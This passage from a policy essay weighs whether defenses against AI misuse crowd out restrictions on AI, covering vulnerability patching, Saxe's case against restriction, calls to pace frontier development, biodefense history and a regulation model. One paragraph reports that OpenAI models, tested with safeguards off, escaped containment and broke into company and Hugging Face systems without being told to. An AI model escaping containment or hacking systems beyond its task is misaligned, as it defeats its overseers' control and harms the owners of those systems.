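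The count of 629 fixes is well above the 217 that VulnCheck found marked as fixed. The total of 37,966 findings is a poor measure of how much work maintainers have left undone, because Anthropic had sent them only 5,087. Most of the total are candidates that no outside firm has checked. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without independent review, so some of those may be false alarms. The count of fixes, however, includes any fix a maintainer has released, even if few users have installed it.

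Software flaws get fixed much faster when a company repairs its own code. Anthropic reported that by late May, business customers had used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. By contrast, some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

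Early funding went mostly to finding software flaws, which was already getting easier. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model, but gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations. The credits can be used to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay volunteers to review the patches. In June the company said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

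### Saxe's case against restriction

Joshua Saxe, who works on AI and computer security, argues that limits on AI models make this problem worse. He published *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) on July 1, the day Fable 5 came back online. He starts by observing that attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws, so the outcome depends on who adopts it and how fast.

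He expects defenders to gain more from better models than attackers will. Defenders are far more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. He says skilled attackers can already break into any organization they like, so a better model adds less to what they can do.

Saxe thinks attackers will avoid services where a dedicated team monitors and blocks them. They can instead use open-weight models, which he puts only a few months behind the best closed ones, and retrain them to remove the safeguards. Restrictions on closed models, which a company runs on its own servers, would then mainly affect defenders who follow the rules, leaving them with worse tools.

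The usual reply is that attackers exploit flaws faster than defenders patch them. Anthropic warned in May of a dangerous interim period "while vulnerabilities are being rapidly discovered and slowly patched". Defenders have to find each flaw, write and test a fix, and persuade people to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has not yet fixed.

Which side is right depends heavily on what attackers can get elsewhere. Suppose attackers need 10 days with a model to turn a flaw into an attack, and defenders need 30 days to fix it and install the fix. If both get the model on the same day, the flaw is open to attack for 20 days. If defenders get it at least 20 days earlier, they finish in time, which is the argument for a program like Glasswing. But if attackers already have an equally good open-weight model, and a small software maintainer outside the program gets access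 a month after the attackers, the flaw in the maintainer's software is open to attack for 50 days. As Saxe argues, a restriction does harm when it keeps out defenders but not attackers.

If Anthropic's tests were fair, the June export order looks like a restriction of that kind, because weaker models could already do what had alarmed the government. The April limit is easier to defend because it probably gave Anthropic's partners a head start. Anthropic expected many rivals to need 6 to 12 months to build comparable models.

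Saxe also points out that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for years without causing a crisis. That was a reasonable point about the weaker models available in July, but newer evidence weakens it. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes agents that can now carry out long hacking operations using open-weight models. The same evidence also supports his view that such capabilities will spread whatever governments do.

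His position is less sweeping than his title suggests. He wants powerful closed models to be widely available, but "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response", which are mild restrictions. He goes further on open-weight models and wants American companies to release stronger ones, because he thinks the help this would give attackers is less dangerous than having the world's servers run on Chinese models. That is a geopolitical judgment. Slow patching is a stronger argument against releasing open-weight models than against wide access to closed ones, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model that attackers run on their own machines.

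### The defender's window and the calls to slow down

During the summer, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. During the testing, the models escaped the systems meant to contain them and broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The incident led to calls for more defense and for slower development, sometimes from the same people.

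In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saw it as a preview of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do, and urged organizations to improve their security faster than ever before. On October 21 the company published a blueprint for governments, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. This is close to Toner's adaptation buffer, but puts more emphasis on defenders having the better tools.

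The blueprint combines defense and restriction in one program. OpenAI wants governments to test models before release, help defenders find and fix weaknesses, and work with companies on "pacing the frontier", which means slowing development of the most capable models so that safety can keep up. It also wants laws requiring developers, companies that run or deploy models, and users to secure their systems. Most of those requirements would make defenses compulsory.

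OpenAI offered detailed proposals on cybersecurity in October but only promised that proposals on pacing would follow soon. It also has more to gain from defense because it sells a security service, *Daybreak*, which offers defenders $1 billion in credits. More than 100 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Companies can agree on defense much more easily than on a limit on their own products, so defense could displace restrictions even if nobody feels safer.

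In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in preventing risks was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that prevention could catch up. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

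In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself. Anthropic also voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

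Some critics thought this was far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

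Amodei mainly wants the extra time for work on keeping AI systems under control, so his proposal is only partly about misuse. A slowdown by a few companies could leave defenders against misuse worse off. Suppose open-weight models reach each new level of hacking ability six months after the leading developers do. If the leaders hold back a new capability for three months and the open-weight developers don't slow down, vetted defenders get it only three months before attackers do, instead of six. The effect would be smaller if the open-weight developers make progress partly by copying the leaders, as Anthropic says some do. The delay would also give defenders three more months to work on fixing the flaws they already know about.

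### Biology

Defenses against engineered pathogens attracted funding in the same period, and AI developers tightened limits on their models' use in biology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards to keep it from helping anyone build biological weapons, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would be of real use for that purpose. In July OpenAI began applying its strictest biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer.

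In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". It did not say how much would go to each, and resilience covers much more than biology, so the amount intended for biodefense is unclear. OpenAI's direct investments in biodefense were far smaller than the total commitment. In November, for example, it led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, which works on defenses against biological threats made worse by AI.

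None of this seems to have made developers less cautious. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. When it released Fable 5, it extended the block to most requests about biology and chemistry. It explained that well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and that its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models of this class were better than specialized models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That ability is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

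Anthropic hopes to narrow the block as its classifiers improve, and planned to exempt a small number of vetted researchers in the meantime. It did not cite vaccines, disease surveillance or DNA screening as reasons to be stricter or more lenient.

The clearest loosening of restrictions in biology came in August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, OpenAI retrained one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology. OpenAI found that the retrained model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and was only slightly more capable than open models already available. The company justified the release by what its models and their rivals could do, and did not argue that the world had become better at stopping a pathogen.

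With US rules on DNA screening, by contrast, a defense and a restriction on AI weakened together because both belonged to a program that a new president disliked. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety tests. It had also led to a framework under which federally funded scientists would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. In May he told officials to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline.

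The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the closest a government has come to pairing defense with looser limits. It called for mandatory DNA screening at institutions with federal research funding and encouraged companies to release open-weight models. But it defended open models on the grounds that they help innovation and could spread American technology around the world, and did not claim that screening made them safe enough.

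### Why defense and restriction can rise together

Defenses against AI misuse and restrictions on AI both grew from April to November 2026, although restrictions were loosened in June and October. Defenses may still have weakened support for restrictions, because models also became more dangerous during those months, and a growing danger justifies more of both.

The earlier worked example shows how this can hide a trade-off. There, misuse would do 100 units of harm a year without defenses or restrictions, and the best strictness was 0.5. Suppose better models double the harm to 200 units while new defenses stop 40 percent of it. The best strictness is then 0.6, but without the new defenses it would have been 1, a complete ban. An observer would see defenses and restrictions rising together and might conclude that they don't compete, because the record doesn't show how strict the restrictions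 would have been without the defenses.

The record also provides less evidence than the number of dates suggests, because two companies and one government made nearly all the decisions, reacting to each other and to the same few events. Eight months is also very little time for complacency to develop. People have little reason to feel safe while new flaws are found faster than maintainers can fix them, so a better test would come after several quiet years.

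The reasons companies announce are useful but incomplete evidence of why they loosen limits. Anthropic would be unlikely to admit that it released a model because a rival was catching up, and its staff may have felt more comfortable with the June release because partners had been patching for two months. Still, if better defenses had become a common reason for loosening limits, companies would probably have said so, since it sounds better than citing competition. The next good test will be when Anthropic ends its pause on new releases, which it has said depends on better filters. If it resumes releases while the filters are still weak and cites the number of flaws defenders have fixed, that would be the clearest case so far of a defense displacing a restriction.

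## Whether restrictions lead societies to neglect defense

Restrictions on AI are too new to show whether they lead societies to neglect defense. But governments have restricted biological weapons since the early 1970s and access to the smallpox virus since the early 1980s, and some defenses shrank in both cases. These cases support the claim that restrictions weaken defense only if the defenses shrank because people trusted the restrictions, or because the restrictions used up effort that defense needed.

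### US biodefense after 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defense. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, concludes that at some point between 1969 and 1971 the Soviet government decided to set up a huge new program to make better biological weapons through genetic engineering. It ran the program for more than 20 years, in violation of international law. According to a review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), the Soviet effort involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

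American spending figures for these years cover different things, so the table says what each one includes.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Army biological program, weapons and defense | $38 million |
| 1969 | Army biological program, weapons and defense | $31 million |
| 1973 | Army biological defense program | $11.8 million |
| 1973 | Army defense research and development only | $10.2 million |
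| 1976 | Army defense research and development only | $14.4 million |
| 1984 | Medical defense research only | $29.2 million |
| 1989 | Medical defense research only | $69.9 million |
| 2007 | All federal spending on biological weapons threats | About $6.2 billion |

The drop from $38 million to $11.8 million is poor evidence of neglect, because the earlier figures include spending on weapons. Part of the drop also came before the ban. A 1977 history released by the US Army (2009) attributes the decline up to 1969 to the cost of the Vietnam War and to disarmament efforts at the United Nations. From 1973 to 1976, spending on defense research grew by about 10 percent after inflation. The Convention came into force in 1975, so if it had reassured officials, we would expect spending to fall in those years.

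Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, gives a bleaker account. She writes that funding in 1975 was the lowest since the Second World War and that the programs were "essentially mothballed". But she combines chemical and biological research, so funding for biological defense could still have risen slightly.

A program can grow slightly and still be far too small. In 1977 the Army had about 460 people at its medical institute for infectious diseases and about 40 working on detectors, masks and decontamination. Seven analysts at a proving ground in Utah had the job of assessing how vulnerable the country and its forces were to biological attack. Intelligence agencies were also watching, and defenders need fewer people than attackers, but this was still a thin effort against a program as large as the Soviet one.

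Trust in the Convention was probably not the reason. Wright says the treaty, which had no inspectors, depended largely on the good faith of its members. She thinks Nixon's advisers favored renunciation partly because cheap weapons of mass destruction would help weak countries threaten strong ones, and partly because they doubted the weapons had much military use. Officials with those doubts had a reason to spend little on defense with or without a ban, so the doubts may have led to both the restriction and the small defense budget.

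The Army's history doesn't sound complacent either. It warns that genetic engineering might make biological weapons easier to control and therefore more useful, and says that "any association with the program is anathema". If the ban deepened this stigma, it could have weakened defense without making anyone feel safer. But the stigma was much older than the ban. The secretary of war called biological warfare "dirty business" in 1942.

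The ban also affected defense directly, because weapons research and defense research had shared scientists and buildings. The government gave the weapons plant in Arkansas to the Food and Drug Administration and set aside laboratories at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, for cancer research. Fort Detrick's plant scientists moved to the Department of Agriculture, where they kept working on defenses against crop disease. Britain cut back as well, handing its military microbiology laboratory at Porton Down to the civilian public health service in 1979, during wider defense cuts.

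A country's rivals may not believe it has restricted a weapons program even when it has. The Soviet government was suspicious of Nixon's decision. When Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet program that the American one was still running.

### When alarm raises both

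Congress greatly increased spending on biodefense in the 1980s, with the Convention still in force. Funding for medical defense research roughly doubled after inflation between 1984 and 1989. *Biological Warfare* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says Congress was responding to Pentagon information that more countries had, or might have, offensive programs. The Army's senior analyst put the number at ten, up from four in 1972. If the treaty had made Congress complacent, evidence of a growing threat was enough to change that.

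Much of the extra money did little for defense against known threats. GAO examined 218 research projects worth about $239 million and found that 49 dealt with microbes or toxins that military intelligence had not identified as weapons. It couldn't tell whether another 57 did. Together, these projects made up about 40 percent of the total value. Army researchers thought the official definition of a threat was too narrow, because it covered only agents that intelligence agencies believed someone was developing or producing as weapons. They had a point, since waiting for such evidence can easily mean missing a well-hidden weapons program. But GAO noted that the researchers' own criteria would have allowed work on almost any microbe.

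After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States strengthened both restrictions and defense. A law passed that October barred certain people from possessing listed pathogens and toxins. A 2002 law required laboratories holding these agents to register and their staff to pass background checks. Meanwhile, spending on civilian biodefense rose from well under $1 billion a year to several billion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) estimates that by mid-2007 the government had spent or allocated over $40 billion, across 11 departments and agencies, to address the threat of biological weapons.

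Less than 2 percent of that money went to prevention. Laboratories bear much of the cost of locks, record-keeping and background checks, so the small share doesn't show that the government neglected restrictions. Prevention funding also grew alongside defense funding, more than doubling between 2007 and 2009, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The 2009 budget provided another $2.175 billion for a program to buy vaccines and drugs for civilians.

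The simplest explanation is that people who feared another attack wanted both tighter control of pathogens and more vaccines. Stricter rules may still have displaced some spending on defenses, since nobody knows how much Congress would have spent without them. But if they did, fear of another attack increased that spending by much more than the rules reduced it.

### Smallpox vaccination

People did trust the limits on who could hold the smallpox virus, and they were mostly right to. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Governments then destroyed or handed over their samples until only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, officially held the virus. These limits were a restriction, while vaccination was a defense.

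The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, well before the disease was eradicated. There had been no US cases since 1949, but the vaccine was still killing people. In 1968, about 14 million Americans were vaccinated and nine died of complications. Vaccinating everyone also took money and doctors' time. By the mid-1980s every country had stopped routine vaccination. This was rational offsetting, at least for natural smallpox, because the vaccine had become more dangerous than the disease.

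The risk of a smallpox attack had fallen less than it seemed. Zilinskas lists smallpox among the weapons agents of the older Soviet program, so one of the two governments officially allowed to keep the virus had also prepared to use it. Still, continuing to vaccinate everyone would have been hard to justify, because at nine deaths a year it would have killed about 260 Americans between 1972 and 2001, when there was no smallpox attack.

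A large reserve of smallpox vaccine would have been a much better defense than continued routine vaccination, since it harms nobody until doctors use it. In 2001 the United States had only about 15 million doses, enough for roughly 5 percent of its population. After the anthrax letters, it bought enough for everyone. The small reserve is better evidence of neglect than the end of routine vaccination, and confidence in eradication was probably one reason the reserve was so small.

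The end of vaccination also left people more vulnerable to mpox, a related virus against which the smallpox vaccine gives roughly 85 percent protection. Experts advising WHO knew this but judged, reasonably at the time, that mpox spread too poorly between people to justify continued vaccination. WHO monitored the virus in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo until 1986.

The decision to stop smallpox vaccination became less reasonable as unvaccinated children grew up. In one part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the rate of mpox cases in 2006 and 2007 was about 20 times what it had been in the early 1980s. In 2022 mpox spread around the world, and by May 2023 countries had confirmed more than 87,000 cases. Lost immunity was one cause, but the virus had also reached sexual networks in which it spread much more easily than before.

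Continuing mass vaccination would have been a bad way to prevent this, because the old vaccine is dangerous for people with HIV, which was spreading widely in central Africa during those decades. Better monitoring and a safer vaccine for people at high risk would have made more sense. A safer vaccine existed by 2022, but the United States had only about 2,400 usable doses. It had let most of its roughly 20 million doses expire while it waited for a longer-lasting version. The Congo, where the danger was greatest, received its first mpox vaccines in September 2024. Poor planning and lack of money explain these failures better than trust in eradication does.

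### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A restriction can also reduce protection when everyone judges the risk correctly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, models two companies, a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that then adapts it into a product for a particular use, such as health care. Each can pay to improve the product's performance and safety, and they share the revenue.

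In the simplest version, each unit of safety in the finished product earns 1, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds x units of safety pays x². It gains 0.5 for each extra unit, while its costs rise at a rate of 2x, so it stops adding safety at x = 0.25. Both companies do this, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4. The product is already safer than that, but the developer can now add no safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. Before the rule, the developer's profit from safety was 0.25 (half of 0.5) minus a cost of 0.0625, or 0.1875. Now it gets half of 0.4 at no cost, for a profit of 0.2. Total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

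In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its effort. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, unless it is so strict that the companies abandon the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that, across a wide range of costs, some weak rule on the specialist backfires if both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. In their simulations, letting the companies negotiate how to split the revenue didn't solve the problem.

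Rules on both companies can work much better. If the developer must supply safety of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety is twice what it was without regulation. Each company's total profit, including what it earns from performance, also rises, from 0.375 to about 0.44. Both companies gain from a safer product, but without the rules neither could rely on the other to do its share.

A rule on the developer alone is the most relevant case for the second claim because it is closest to the AI restrictions discussed so far. In the model, such a rule never lowers total safety. If the developer has to supply 0.3, the specialist still adds 0.25. But this result assumes that extra safety earns the same amount however safe the product already is. If customers cared less about further improvements to a fairly safe product, the specialist would add less. The model also has no competing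 developers and treats safety as a feature of the product, so it doesn't cover defenses such as vaccines that protect people from any AI model.

### Is weak government the real cause?

Weak government is a rival explanation for the neglect of defense, one that doesn't involve a false sense of security. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that decades of added procedures and opportunities to block policies have made the US government bad at the cooperation that resilience needs but a quick restriction doesn't. As evidence, they say they had yet to see concrete federal action even on policies that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

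The history of biodefense partly fits this explanation. Nixon renounced biological weapons in a single announcement, but the Senate didn't approve the Biological Weapons Convention until December 1974. GAO found in 1990 that the Army was studying about 23 of the same microbes and toxins as civilian health agencies, and that Army staff didn't search those agencies' research databases before starting projects. Yet after 2001 Congress quickly provided billions of dollars to 11 departments and agencies, so a badly organized government can spend heavily on defense once it is frightened, though it may not spend the money well.

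If weak government is the main problem, neither repealing restrictions on AI nor warning officials against complacency would do much for defense. Officials would need money, staff and clear responsibility for protecting hospitals or tracking disease.

But even under this explanation, restrictions could still contribute to the neglect of defense. An official under pressure to do something about AI misuse may choose a restriction because it is quick, and then move on to another problem. The restriction would have relieved the pressure to build defenses, even if the official still thought the danger was serious. Kapoor and Narayanan don't test whether this happens. Researchers could do so by comparing similar threats with and without restrictions, to see whether governments do less for defense where a restriction came first.

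Kapoor and Narayanan also describe a restriction that threatened defense directly, rather than by making people complacent. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, because criminals could use encryption to hide. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, it would have weakened a defense that protects almost everyone.

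### When neglect is most likely

Restrictions seem most likely to lead people to neglect defense when people believe the restrictions are complete. Eradicating smallpox came close to a complete restriction on the virus, which helps explain the small reserve of smallpox vaccine. Few people believe limits on AI are complete, since open-weight models trail the best models by only months. People might trust a narrower control more. If every leading American model refused to help with dangerous biology, officials might think the problem was solved, even though attackers could still use an open-weight model without such limits.

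Societies are also more likely to neglect defense when they see few attacks, just as households behind a levee that keeps out small floods may prepare less for large ones. American biodefense grew after reports of foreign weapons programs and again after the anthrax letters. Attacks with pathogens are much rarer than attacks on computers, so restrictions are more likely to weaken biodefense than software security.

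Restriction and defense may also compete for the same budget, though the evidence for this is weaker. The Army's biological program as a whole was squeezed by the Vietnam War, not by a restriction. AI limits cost companies far more than they cost the government, and companies are paying for much of the defensive work announced in 2026. Competition for money is more likely if one agency pays for both inspecting AI developers and preparing for pandemics. Its inspectors would have deadlines and companies waiting for answers, while vaccine reserves and disease surveillance could be put off for another year without anyone noticing.
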